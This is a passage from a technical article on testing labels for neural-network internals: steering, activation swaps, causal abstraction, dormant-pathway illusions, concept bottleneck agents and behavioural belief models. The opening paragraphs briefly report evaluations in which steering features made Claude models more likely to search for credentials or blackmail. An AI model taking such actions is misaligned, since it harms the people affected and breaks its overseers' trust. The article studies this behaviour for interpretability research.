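| Up, at moderate strength | Less frequent | Often refused and flagged the task as unsafe |

The researchers measured refusals separately from credential searches, because the two directions would have looked equivalent if only the searches had been counted. They tested a range of steering strengths, expressed as fractions of the activations' average length, and note that the effect appeared well before the output became incoherent. In some other settings, moderate upward steering increased the misbehaviour and stronger steering led to refusal.

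Anthropic proposes that the feature represents both the risky action and its badness, so weak steering makes the action more salient and strong steering triggers refusal. The researchers note in support that the ten emotion vectors most similar to the feature all represent unpleasant, intense emotions, but the similarity is slight, with a maximum cosine of 0.13. The detailed results come from one transcript, again without random directions for comparison, so the two opposite effects are better established than the explanation.

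Anthropic's interpretability team steered Claude Haiku 4.5 with similar-looking desperation features, and only one led to blackmail. The other features provide a more demanding comparison than random directions because they control for the topic as well as for the act of steering. However, the team chose the features by hand and tested them in a single scenario.

A steering result may also stop holding as a model changes. While working on Mythos Preview, Anthropic found that the effects of individual features often changed during later training. A developer relying on such a feature would therefore need to repeat the test on the version it releases. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published that September, uses natural language autoencoders in its section on the model's internals to describe activations from an early version of the model. That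 section reports no steering to test whether the described states affect the model's behaviour.

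## Swapping a dimension's value between two situations

Steering raises or lowers a dimension's value by a chosen amount. An interchange intervention, also called swapping or activation patching, replaces that value with the exact value the dimension has in another situation. The experimenter then has to predict from the label how the agent will behave with the new value.

### How a swap works

The researcher chooses two inputs. The base is the situation the agent faces, and the source is the situation that supplies the new value. For a direction v of length 1, the steps are:

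1. Run the model on the source and record the dimension's value there, v·h_s.
2. Run the model on the base as far as the same layer, which gives the activations h_b.
3. Replace h_b with h′ = h_b + (v·h_s − v·h_b)v. This changes the value along v and leaves every perpendicular direction alone.
4. Let the rest of the network run, and compare the agent's action with the one the label predicts.

If v = (1, 0), h_b = (3, 4) and h_s = (1, 9), the result is (1, 4). A resampling ablation uses the same arithmetic, but the researcher draws the source at random and measures whether the behaviour still depends on the concept. In a swap, the researcher chooses the source for its concept value and predicts a particular new behaviour.

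Adding 2 to the delivery robot's z at night produced +3, a value that never occurs. A swap avoids this because it can only set z to −1 or +1. The layer's combination of values may still be unnatural. Swapping z from noon into midnight, for example, gives z its daylight value while the rest of the layer still reflects a dark camera image.

The choice of source can also separate two labels that fit the same steering results. For example, the base could be a dark, clear path and the source a path at noon with a ladder across it. If z means "caution", the robot should keep slowing, because the source also calls for caution. If z means "darkness", slowing should fall from 0.9 to 0.1, and in the direct robot it does. A swap therefore tests whether a label is right about both which situations give the dimension a value and how that value affects behaviour.

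If the label is right and the dimension drives the agent's behaviour, swapping in a value from a source situation with the same concept value as the base should leave the behaviour unchanged, however much the two situations differ otherwise. Swapping in a value from a source with a different concept value should change the behaviour to match. If the behaviour changes in the first case, the dimension carries something else that the agent uses, or the swap itself disturbs the network. If the behaviour doesn't change to match in the second case, the agent may not use the dimension, or may have another copy of the information.

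Researchers also swap the values of whole layers to find where a computation happens, such as a language-model agent's decision to call a tool. To test a label, however, they must swap the labelled dimension's value and nothing else.

### Cheese in a maze

In 2023, Mini and colleagues tested both predictions on a maze-solving network that Langosco and others had trained with the cheese always in the top-right 5-by-5 corner of the maze. When the cheese is elsewhere, the network sometimes goes to it and sometimes heads for the corner. They studied its choices at "decision squares", where the paths to the cheese and to the corner separate. In about 5,000 mazes with such a square, the network reached the cheese 71.4 per cent of the time. A simple classifier using three distances, such as the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese, predicted the outcome with 82.4 per cent accuracy.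 The network was more likely to go to the cheese when it was close.

The researchers then replaced the activations of all eleven cheese-tracking channels with those from another maze, and checked whether the most likely action at the decision square changed. Across 200 mazes, that action changed in 40 per cent when the other maze had its cheese in a different place, and in 11 per cent when the cheese was in the same place.

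The difference supports the label, but 40 per cent is hard to judge by itself. The right action may be the same for two cheese locations, and distant cheese often doesn't affect the network's action. In the researchers' examples, values from a maze with cheese near the top-right corner drew the network towards that cheese's location, while values from a maze with cheese far from the corner usually left it heading for the corner. The 40 per cent also includes changes of action that don't lead towards the new location. A better comparison would be how often moving the real cheese changes the action, and in which direction.

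The 11 per cent shows that replacing these channels has some effect besides changing the cheese's location. Mini and colleagues conclude that the channels also have a weak influence through other features of the maze. Mixing activations from two mazes might also change a close decision, whatever the channels represent. A second experiment is relevant here because it included randomly chosen channels as a control. It measured the average change in action probabilities over every open square in 30 mazes.

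| Channels replaced | Source has cheese in the same place (%) | Source has cheese in a random place (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eleven cheese-tracking channels | 0.88 | 1.26 |
| Eleven random channels | 0.60 | 0.54 |

Only the cheese-tracking channels had a larger effect when the cheese's location varied, as the label predicts. But about 70 per cent of their effect (0.88 out of 1.26) appeared even when the location stayed the same, and replacing random channels had roughly two thirds of that 0.88 effect. The researchers say these results are somewhat weaker than they would expect if the hypothesis were entirely accurate. "Cheese location" is a good partial label for the channels, which evidently also carry other information or are sensitive to being mixed.

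The same study used direct edits to measure how much control the channels give. With the cheese removed, the researchers set one activation in channel 55 to +5.5, a strength they had tuned on a single maze, and calculated how likely the network was to walk straight to the corresponding square. Their score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the correct actions along the path, which makes long and short paths comparable. On 13-by-13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 for the single edit and 0.695 for edits to all eleven channels. This control was far from complete, since at a constant 0.647 per step the network would finish a ten-step path without a wrong turn only about 1 per cent of the time. Squares far from the route to the top-right corner were the hardest to target.

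The network also has a tendency to go to the top-right corner that is separate from its cheese-seeking. The researchers built a "top-right vector" by taking the network's activations on a maze whose path had been extended further into the corner and subtracting its activations on the original maze. Adding this vector made the network more likely to head to the corner, but subtracting it did not make it less likely. They also built a "cheese vector" from the difference between activations with and without cheese. Subtracting this vector reduced cheese-seeking, but adding it had no effect. The cheese vector from one maze also worked in another, but only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position, which is further evidence that the vector encodes the cheese's location.

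### Causal abstraction

Causal abstraction extends the paired prediction from one dimension and one concept to a whole explanation of how a network works. The explanation is a high-level causal model, a small program whose variables have human-readable names. For two-digit addition, the program might add the ones digits, set a variable called "carry" to 1 if the sum exceeds 9, and use the carry when it adds the tens digits.

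An alignment states which part of the network corresponds to each variable, and how to translate that part's activations into the variable's values. Let τ be the translation from network states to program states. The explanation is correct if, for every intervention on the program and the matching intervention on the network,

τ(network state after the intervention) = program state τ(network state) after the matching intervention.

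In other words, intervening and then translating gives the same result as translating and then intervening. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that this agreement alone doesn't establish where in the network each variable is represented. A stricter version, constructive abstraction, assigns each variable its own non-overlapping block of the network.

Researchers can't check every intervention, so they test a sample of swaps and report the interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the network's answer matches the program's. The first swap below comes from *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026). The other swaps and all the network's answers are invented for illustration.

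| Base | Source | Carry before and after | Program's answer | Network's answer | Match |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 + 64 | 18 + 11 | 1, then 0 | 81 | 81 | Yes |
| 18 + 11 | 27 + 64 | 0, then 1 | 39 | 29 | No |
| 27 + 64 | 38 + 45 | 1, then 1 | 91 | 91 | Yes |
| 18 + 11 | 42 + 35 | 0, then 0 | 29 | 29 | Yes |

Three of the four answers match, so the accuracy is 75 per cent. A dimension that the network ignores would still score 50 per cent, because swapping its value never changes the answer, and the last two swaps should not change it. The two kinds of swap are therefore worth reporting separately. Here, the answer matches in both swaps that should leave it unchanged, but in only one of the two that should change it.

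### Learning which direction to swap

A concept rarely occupies a single activation, so researchers have to search for the direction to swap. The standard method is distributed alignment search (DAS), developed by Geiger and others. It trains a direction, or a small set of directions, so that swapping along it makes the network give the same answers as a program for the task. Researchers need this program before they study the network, and many behaviours don't have one.

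*Programmable Semantic Interventions* (Muratore and Mathis, November 2026) replaces the program with a short declaration, in which the researcher lists the answers the variable can produce and states which of them a swap should yield. Suppose the variable is the position of the correct option in a multiple-choice question. The base asks what colour coconuts are, with options labelled X, C, P and A, and "brown" is the second option. The source is a different question whose fourth option is correct. After the swap, the model should answer A, the base's own fourth label, rather than copy the source's answer word for word.

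The expected answer after a swap is the model's own answer to the source question, even if that answer is wrong. In a test on school science questions, Gemma-2-2B gave the source's answer after 94.8 per cent of swaps between questions held out from training. In the 111 swaps where the model had answered the source question wrongly, its wrong answer carried over 85.9 per cent of the time. When the researchers trained the directions on the correct answers instead, the figure was 72.1 per cent. The model's own answers are the better target for a label such as "chosen option", because the label describes the model's choice.

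The new method and DAS performed about equally well on multiple-choice questions when given the same data and amount of training. For the carry in Llama-3.1-8B, they reached 64 and 65 per cent at their best layers, so neither found directions that reliably behave like a carry. The declaration also saves little work for the carry, since listing the possible answers requires doing the sums.

Swaps along the learned directions worked less reliably with some option labels. When both questions used lowercase letters, every swap worked. When the base question used digits, only 45 to 49 per cent of swaps worked, although the model answered 95 per cent of such questions correctly. The model apparently doesn't rely on these directions alone when the labels are digits. Muratore and Mathis also warn that other directions may pass the swap test too, and that directions which pass may change the answer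 through a pathway unrelated to the variable.

### Dormant pathways

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, used a network with three hidden units to show how that can happen. For an input x, the hidden activations are h = (x, 0, x), and the output is 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x. The third unit passes x to the output. The first also contains x, but its output weight is zero. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so the researchers call it dormant.

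With x = 1 as the base and x = 5 as the source, swapping the third unit gives (1, 0, 5) and an output of 5, as expected. We can instead swap along v = (1/√2, 1/√2, 0), which combines the unread unit with the dormant one. The difference between source and base is (4, 0, 4), and its component along v is (2, 2, 0), so the new activations are (3, 2, 1) and the output is 2·2 + 1 = 5. This swap also passes the test, although v leaves out the only unit that normally carries the signal. It passes because it takes information about x from the unread unit and writes it into the dormant one.

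They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 Small, using unfinished sentences in which one of two named people gives something to the other. If the sentence introduces Mary and John and then has John handing over some milk, the model should continue with "Mary". Earlier research had found that the model uses the position of the repeated name. They trained directions to carry this position, then swapped the values along those directions between sentences that differed only in the order of the two names. If a direction carries the position, the swap should make the model prefer the wrong name. The first column below gives the average reduction in the model's preference for the right name, measured in log-odds. A reduction of 100 per cent means the average preference has disappeared, and a larger reduction means it has reversed.

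| What the researchers swapped | Reduction in preference (%) | Answers changed to the wrong name (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Direction in an MLP layer | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole MLP layer | −8 | 0.0 |
| Direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |

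At least 2,304 of the MLP layer's 3,072 dimensions have no effect on its output, and the "disconnected part" of the direction lies in these dimensions. Removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and swapping the whole layer slightly strengthened the right answer. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the direction works through a dormant pathway and call its apparent meaning an illusion. They also found a direction with an even stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers.

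The residual stream is the running total of the outputs of all earlier layers. There, the researchers defined the disconnected part of the direction as the part that cannot be read by three attention heads that copy the right name. Removing this part made little difference. The direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that most affects those heads' choice between the names. Because the swap agrees with the known mechanism here, the researchers present this direction as a success for the method.

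Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the term "illusion". They applied the removal test to the third unit of the toy network, which everyone agrees carries the signal. Part of that unit's direction, (0, 0, 1), lies among combinations that the output weights cancel. After removing that part, the swap from 1 to 5 gives an output of only 1.8, so the unit keeps 20 per cent of its effect and fails the test. They argue more generally that a network's activations naturally vary in directions that later layers ignore, so a good direction may include some of that variation.

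Wu and colleagues also dispute the evidence from GPT-2. The MLP direction changed the answer in only 4.2 per cent of swaps, which they read as a failure to find anything, since the model does the task correctly more than 90 per cent of the time. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components often contribute to one answer, so a component that shifts the log-odds halfway matters even if it rarely changes the answer. In another experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may learn only to return the source's answer.

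The reply shows that the removal test can reject a good direction, so failing it doesn't prove that a direction is an illusion. But a successful swap can still support a wrong label. A researcher who swapped only the MLP direction could easily conclude that GPT-2 gets the names' positions from this layer, even though the layer as a whole contributes almost nothing to that task. The result with random weights is even harder to reconcile with the idea that a successful swap reveals something the layer has learned.

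### When a part does more than the whole

In both halves of the GPT-2 experiment, swapping a single direction had a larger effect than swapping the complete set of activations that contains it. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) explain in *Whose Effect Is It?* that, for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of a layer's activations add up to the effect of swapping the whole, so one part can have a larger effect than the whole only if the remaining parts together move the output the opposite way.

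In one example, researchers swap Qwen2.5-0.5B's activations just before the output as it processes a film review. Swapping all of them has the same effect as replacing the review. Swapping along one direction trained by DAS has three times that effect, so the remaining directions must contribute roughly minus two times the effect. Across six small models, swapping along the trained direction had between 2.0 and 4.8 times the effect of replacing the review.

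The usual training objective for DAS keeps rewarding larger effects, which favours such directions. When the researchers changed only the objective, to target the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess disappeared across fourteen models. A larger effect is therefore not evidence that a direction isolates the concept better. They recommend swapping the whole set of activations as a reference, because it needs no training and shows what the network itself transmits at that point.

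However, the comparison has to allow for cancellation. If two parts of a layer normally cancel, swapping the whole layer has no effect even though later layers use both parts. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this as an equivalent account of their finding in GPT-2's MLP layer, but they think it is unlikely that there is a reason for so many layers to contain such exactly balanced pairs.

### Joining two unrelated directions

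The dormant unit in the toy network is always zero, so checking a dimension's ordinary range might expose the problem. Sutter and colleagues show that a swap can succeed for the wrong reason even when both directions are active in normal use. They invented a grammar rule in which a masculine subject takes a singular verb and a feminine subject takes a plural one, as in "The woman next to the counter are". The language model Pythia-1b doesn't follow this rule, but they were still able to train an alignment under which swapping the subject's gender changed the verb's number.

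The alignment combines two directions, one that distinguishes masculine from feminine subjects and one that controls whether the verb is singular or plural. The first matches the part of the label about which situations it applies to, and the second matches the part about its effect, but the model itself doesn't connect them. The researchers call the result a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear alignment exists whenever the first direction separates the two groups cleanly enough relative to the change needed along the second.

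The same thing happened with the carry, a plausible variable and so more likely to mislead people than an absurd rule. DAS normally uses a rotation, which keeps lengths and angles unchanged, but rotations had failed to align the carry in Llama-3.1-8B. The swaps worked after the researchers allowed slightly more freedom by also stretching and mixing two of the rotated coordinates.

They ablated those two dimensions to test whether the model used them. Accuracy on addition fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent, while removing random pairs of dimensions left it at 99.12 on average (standard deviation 0.13). The drop is slightly larger than chance would suggest, but far too small for dimensions that are supposed to hold the carry. The researchers note that the network may have compensated for the loss. In a further test, they linked the direction that distinguishes carries to changes in the answer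 other than 10, a link that no correct method of addition would need.

They also mapped the model's answers across the whole plane of the two dimensions. For real subject-verb agreement, sentences with plural subjects already lay in the region where the model produces plural verbs. For the carry, the two groups of sums differed along one diagonal, but the model's answer changed along the other. If a dimension drives the behaviour its label describes, its ordinary values should already lie where they produce that behaviour.

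### Alignments flexible enough to fit anything

Linear alignments at least limit the matches a search can find. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that without such a limit, swap tests can match almost any network to almost any program for the same task. The proof assumes, among other things, that every layer preserves all the information about the input and can be set to produce any output. A sufficiently flexible alignment can then identify the input from the activations, compute what the program would output, and write in activations that produce that output, so the alignment does the computation that the researcher wants to attribute to the network.

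The same researchers showed that this can happen in practice. On the task with the two names, they trained non-linear alignments on untrained Pythia models with random weights and reached an interchange accuracy of 100 per cent. They also aligned the program with small trained models that can't do the task. Similarly, a probe can be so powerful that it learns the answer itself, and an untrained network is a useful baseline for both problems.

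The usual remedy is to allow only linear alignments, which followed the model's own progress during training more closely. But this assumes that networks store concepts linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports no known case of a pretrained large language model storing a causal variable non-linearly, though small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences do. With this restriction, a researcher could miss such a variable, and the carry experiment shows that linear alignments can also produce false matches.

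Testing an alignment on new examples provides a separate check. An alignment that has found a variable for the position of a name should work for any name. But when Sutter and colleagues trained a non-linear alignment on one set of names and tested it on another, its accuracy was low.

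## Agents and behaviour models built with named variables

In the tests so far, researchers search a finished network for a dimension to name. A designer can instead build a named variable into the agent, so that the agent must compute it before acting. The name can still be wrong even when the design guarantees that the variable affects behaviour.

### Concept bottleneck policies

Koh and others introduced concept bottleneck models in 2020 for tasks such as grading arthritis from medical images. The network first predicts named concepts, such as the presence of bone spurs, and then computes its answer from those predictions. Grupen (2023), in *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, adapted the design to agents. A concept bottleneck policy turns an observation o into a list of concept values ĉ = f(o), and a second network chooses the action from ĉ alone. Training minimises

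L = L_reward + λ·L_concept,

where the first term falls as the agent earns more reward, the second falls as its concept values approach the true ones, and λ sets the balance. The true values usually come from a simulator. With λ at 0.5 or below, Grupen's policies earned about as much reward as ordinary ones.

In *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023) trained similar policies for a game of tag between two teams of robots. The defenders try to tag the attackers before any attacker reaches a goal. Each defender computes five concepts: whether an attacker is close enough to tag (Range), which way the attackers are coming (Strategy), which attacker to pursue (Target), and the attackers' relative Orientation and Position.

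The researchers overwrote these values during play, and all three effects fit the variables' names. Forcing Strategy to "left" or "right" sent the defenders to that side, and forcing Range to 1 made them far more likely to attempt a tag. Giving both defenders the same Target lowered their win rate.

They also replaced the agent's estimates with the true values. If a variable represents what its name describes, this should help the agent or at least not hurt it. The table shows win rates for teams of two.

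| Concepts set to their true values | Simulation | Real robots |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| All five | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| Range, Strategy and Target | 0.84 | 0.20 |
| All except Strategy | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| Orientation and Position | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The real robots moved differently from the simulated ones, so the policy misjudged several concepts. Correcting all five concepts nearly quadrupled the win rate, which is good evidence that the second half of the network uses the list of concepts roughly as intended. In simulation, however, two of the partial corrections made the win rate lower than it was with no correction.

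Those two drops are small. The main simulation results came from 200 games, and if the override tests used as many, a difference of 4 points between two settings is about one standard error. The robots played only 20 games per setting. If the drops are real, one cause may be that a partial override mixes true values with estimates, a combination that did not occur in training. An override also changes what happens next in the game. Zabounidis and colleagues found that correcting Range and Target but not Strategy made the policy's estimates of Strategy worse.

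*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) reports that, outside games too, setting several concepts to their correct values sometimes increased a standard bottleneck model's errors. The paper attributes this to extra information in the concept values, a problem known as leakage.

### Leakage

Suppose the delivery robot has a built-in variable called "hazard", trained to be 1 when something blocks the path and 0 otherwise. Its actual values are 0.90 for a hazard on the left, 0.99 for one on the right and 0.01 for a clear path, so a cut-off of 0.5 classifies every case correctly. But the steering network has learned to use the difference between 0.90 and 0.99 to choose which way to swerve. If a researcher sets the value to exactly 1 when the hazard is on the left, the robot responds as if the hazard were on the right and swerves left, into the hazard.

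*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) measures leakage as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the output, c the yes-or-no concept and ĉ the graded value. H is entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. If half of the robot's journeys involve a hazard, equally often on either side, knowing only c leaves 1 bit of uncertainty about the swerve on those journeys and none on the others, or 0.5 bits on average. Knowing ĉ leaves none, so the leakage is 0.5 bits.

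In this example the variable carries extra information about the action. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) also describes leakage between concepts, as when the value of "hazard" is slightly higher in the dark. Both kinds can occur even when the concepts are irrelevant to the task. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (2021) found that graded values supported good performance even when the concepts were independent of the task, and that leakage grew as the researchers added random concepts. An agent's success with a set of named variables is therefore weak evidence that it uses what the names describe.

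Designers can prevent leakage by training the concept half separately and rounding its values to 0 or 1 before the second half receives them. Performance can then fall a lot if the concepts leave out something the task requires. When Zabounidis and colleagues removed Orientation and Position from the tag policy, its win rate fell from 0.83 to 0.23. A similar policy with an extra unnamed channel reached 0.51 on average, though its results varied widely between training runs. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) classes such channels as a direct route for leakage. Zabounidis and colleagues trained their channel to be uncorrelated with the concepts, but uncorrelated quantities can still share information.

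Substituting the true values of the named variables directly tests whether a policy relies on leaked information. Grupen did this at every step for agents in Clean Up, a game in which players share the work of removing pollution. Reward fell only slightly, so those policies apparently relied little on leaked information.

In a cooking game, Grupen replaced each agent's estimates about its teammate with a fixed value, one concept at a time. Only replacing the estimate of the teammate's orientation made a difference. The effect was similar for all four compass directions, including those common in ordinary play, so unusual inputs probably didn't cause it. Grupen then trained new agents without the orientation concept, and these depended mainly on whether the teammate was carrying soup.

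Grupen concludes that such agents tend to coordinate through one narrow convention. Leakage would also explain why the dependence moved to another variable, since a network can pass unnamed information through whichever variable is available. Grupen reports the true-value test for the Clean Up agents. Running it on the cooking agents would help distinguish the two explanations, because giving an agent its teammate's true orientation should do no harm if the variable conveys only orientation.

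### A Go agent that receives only a cluster number

*Prism* (Pravetz, 2026) removed graded values. Pravetz first trained an ordinary network to play Go on a 7-by-7 board and recorded the 128 numbers it computed for each position. Pravetz then used k-means, a standard clustering method, to sort the positions into 64 groups based on these numbers. A second policy learned to play with only the nearest group's number as input. It won about 99 per cent of its games against GnuGo, an open-source Go program.

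Pravetz took 500 positions and gave the policy five wrong cluster numbers for each. The chosen move changed in 69.4 per cent of the 2,500 trials. The policy ranks moves using only the cluster number and always plays the top-ranked legal move, so the design already guarantees that the clusters drive the agent's behaviour. The paper presents the result as proof of this, but the percentage only shows how often two clusters lead to different moves.

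This test doesn't show whether a changed move is the right one for the new cluster. Pravetz gave the clusters no descriptive names, so there was no prediction to check. If someone inspected the positions in cluster 16 and named it "defending a weak group", switching to that cluster should produce a defensive move wherever the weak group is. This policy can't do that, because it has one fixed ranking of moves for each cluster. A more accurate name would be "positions where this point is usually best".

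Pravetz also ablated clusters one at a time, playing a random legal move whenever the position belonged to the chosen cluster. The most common cluster, cluster 47, covered 33.0 per cent of positions, and ablating it cut the win rate by 9.4 points. Cluster 16 covered only 15.4 per cent, but ablating it cut the win rate by 48.2 points, from 100 to 51.8 per cent.

The comparison shows that a variable's frequency is a poor guide to its importance. But this ablation replaces the agent's action, whereas the usual kinds replace an internal value and let the network compute the action. It therefore measures how much a random move in those positions harms the agent's performance. A cluster of urgent positions would get a high score whatever its members had in common.

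Two other results from Pravetz make these clusters even harder to name. Repeating the clustering with different random starting points gave an adjusted Rand index of 0.214, where 1 means identical groupings and 0 means no more agreement than chance, so a name that fits cluster 16 in one run may fit no cluster in the next. Winning is also weak evidence of strategy here, because a version of the policy that treated every position as the same cluster still won 97.2 per cent of its games.

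### Naming slots by attribution

Some designers build in the slots for concepts and leave training to fill them. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, trained teams of agents for battles in the video game StarCraft II. Each agent has 16 slots. Slot k has a probability p that its concept is present, and passes on the vector

c = p·c⁺ + (1 − p)·c⁻,

where c⁺ and c⁻ are its "present" and "absent" vectors.

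After training, the researchers gave eleven slots names such as "enemy 3" and "movement direction". A separate decoder had learned to reconstruct the agent's observation from the slots, and the researchers measured how strongly each part of the reconstruction responded to each slot. They then matched each part of the observation to a different slot, choosing the matching with the largest total response.

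This kind of matching always gives a slot a name, even when the name is unwarranted. Suppose slot A has a response of 0.90 for enemy 1 and 0.80 for enemy 2, while slot B has 0.10 and 0.05. Matching A with enemy 1 and B with enemy 2 gives a total of 0.95, and the reverse gives 0.90. The matching therefore names B "enemy 2", although B barely responds to either enemy and A tracks both.

Sun and colleagues tested each slot's influence by fixing its probability at 0 or 1 in a battle that the unmodified team always won. The table shows six of the eleven slots.

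| Slot's name | Win rate with p = 0 | Win rate with p = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy 3 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| The agent's own state | 0.00 | 0.60 |
| Enemy 1 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| Movement direction | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Enemy 5 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Teammate 2 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Each figure comes from ten games, so a drop from 1.00 to 0.90 is one lost game. The largest drops are clearly real and show that the team depends on those slots, but they don't confirm the slots' names. If a slot tracks enemy 3, fixing it at 0 should make the agents neglect enemy 3 while they fight the others normally, but the researchers recorded only whether the team won. The names also don't explain why losing track of enemy 3 should be so much worse than losing track of enemy 5.

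Setting p to 0 also doesn't remove the slot's information. The network computes both c⁺ and c⁻ from the agent's history, so the "absent" vector can still encode where an enemy is.

Some separate evidence supports the name "enemy 1". Over a single battle, that slot was more active when enemy 1 was near, and its activity dropped sharply when enemy 1 died. Making the same comparison for the other four enemies would show whether the slot tracks enemy 1 in particular or any nearby enemy.

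### Codes learned from demonstrations

In imitation learning, a network learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. Li, Song and Ermon (2017), in *InfoGAIL*, applied this to human driving in a racing simulator. Their network receives a camera image and a code c, which the researchers draw at random and keep fixed for the whole drive. One part of the training makes the network's driving hard to tell apart from the human's. Another part makes the code recoverable from the driving, by maximising

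E[log Q(c | τ)] + H(c),

where τ is the drive and Q is the probability that a helper network gives to the correct code. This quantity is never larger than the mutual information between code and drive, so raising it forces the network to drive differently under different codes.

The researchers collected 80 demonstrations of overtaking, some on the left and some on the right, and used a two-valued code. After training, the network overtook on one side when given the first value and on the other when given the second. The helper network correctly sorted 81.9 per cent of individual moments in the human demonstrations, compared with 55.4 per cent for k-means and 90.8 per cent for a network trained with correct labels. In a second set of demonstrations, the code separated inside-lane turns from outside-lane turns.

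Training doesn't determine which value means "left". Li and colleagues assigned the names by looking at the resulting drives, and they note in a simpler example that the order of the codes is "not identifiable". Swapping two names is harmless, but it is more serious that the code can divide the demonstrations in different ways. Suppose the demonstrations vary in lane and speed, with all four combinations equally common. A two-valued code could separate inside from outside or fast from slow. It could also group "inside and fast" with "outside and slow". Each split lets the helper recover the code perfectly, so each scores the maximum of 1 bit. *InfoGAIL* avoided this problem partly because its designers chose demonstrations with two obvious styles and a code with two values.

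This problem is worse for continuous variables. Locatello and others proved in 2019 that unsupervised learning can't guarantee disentanglement, meaning one learned variable for each underlying factor, without further assumptions about the data or the model. The first section's two blends of "caution" and "battery level" show why, since they predict the robot's behaviour as well as the originals do. Requiring the learned variables to be independent doesn't rule out such blends. If the original two are independent and each follows the standard bell curve, the same is true of the blends, so no amount of data can show which pair is the original.

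Locatello and others also trained more than 12,000 models and found that the random seed and settings often mattered more than the choice of method. They found no reliable way to pick out the well-disentangled models without labels. Unsupervised methods can still produce meaningful variables, as *InfoGAIL* did, but the missing assumption then comes from the architecture, the choice of data or luck. A researcher who names such a variable should say which assumption justifies that name over other possible descriptions, and check whether the variable reappears when training starts from another seed.

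Setting the code controls the imitator, and the researchers can repeat that test as often as they like. But the human driver may have chosen a side based on the other car's position, without having any lasting "style" that corresponds to the code.

### Beliefs inferred from answers

The same question arises when researchers fit a variable to a language model's outputs without looking inside the model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, asked whether one number per case could account for a model's answers to many questions. Each case was a patient who might have kidney disease in one task, a player in Werewolf (a game of hidden roles) in another, and the result of a social science experiment in the third. Each task had 500 cases, and they collected 16 answers for each case, including a stated probability, ratings, yes-or-no decisions and bets.

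A single real number could encode any set of answers if the rule for decoding it were complicated enough. The researchers therefore restricted the rules. For a yes-or-no decision a, the fitted model is

logit Pr(a = 1 | z) = α + β·logit(z), with β > 0,

where z is the latent variable, between 0 and 1, and logit(x) = log(x/(1 − x)). A higher z must always make "yes" more likely. The model's stated probability fixes the scale, because its average for a given z must equal z. The 16 answers must also be independent of one another once z is known. These restrictions supply the kind of assumption that an unsupervised code lacks, and they are the reason for calling z a degree of belief.

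The decision changes from mostly "no" to mostly "yes" where logit(z) = −α/β. With α = 1.4 and β = 2, this threshold is z = 0.33. An instruction to act above a probability of one third, a bet that wins two points or loses one, and a rule that penalises missed cases twice as heavily as false alarms all imply the same threshold, so comparing the agent's thresholds under the three tests its consistency.

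For the most capable models, a z inferred from some answers predicted the others well. Concordance, the share of pairs that the prediction ranks correctly, was between 0.8 and 0.95. Using a two-dimensional z brought no detectable improvement. Predictions also remained accurate for types of instruction and subject areas left out of the fitting. Weaker models were less predictable and often needed a higher z to accept a bet than to follow an equivalent instruction. In the best models, the stated probability alone provided over 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers combined.

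### When a predictor names something in the agent

Psychologists have long faced this problem with test scores. A number that predicts a person's answers to fifty questions about worry may not measure something in the person called anxiety. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl argued in 1955 that a concept like anxiety gets its meaning from a network of lawful relationships with observations and other concepts. In construct validation, researchers validate a test by deriving predictions from that network and checking them. On this view, the successful predictions for new kinds of bet and new subjects are evidence for the name "belief", because a belief should guide decisions that the researchers had not used to infer it.

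In 2003, Denny Borsboom and colleagues argued that explaining many answers by one latent variable means treating it as their common cause, which makes sense only if the variable exists apart from the model. They also warned that a model fitted to differences between people doesn't show that the variable operates within any one person.

In Smolin and Wilder's study, cases take the place of people. If a language model had 16 separate rules, one for each question, and they all weighed a patient's age and blood pressure in the same way, one number would predict all 16 answers. That number would describe the patient's risk, but the model would make 16 separate calculations with no shared belief behind them.

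In one of their experiments, two models wrote five different passages of reasoning about the same case and gave a probability several times after each passage. The choice of passage accounted for about half of the variation in the answers. Decisions and stated probabilities also predicted each other better when they followed the same passage. Fixed rules about the patient can't explain that, because the case stayed the same, so something that varies within a case links the answers. It may simply be the written reasoning, which is part of the model's input for each answer.

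Smolin and Wilder present their results as evidence about prediction, and acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that the models have beliefs. They suggest that interpretability researchers can use behavioural models to decide what to look for. In this case, if a dimension inside the model carries z, replacing its value with the one from another patient, without changing the patient's description, should shift all 16 answers by the amounts that the fitted curves give. A dimension that shifted only the stated probability would be better named "reported probability".

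## What to conclude when the tests disagree

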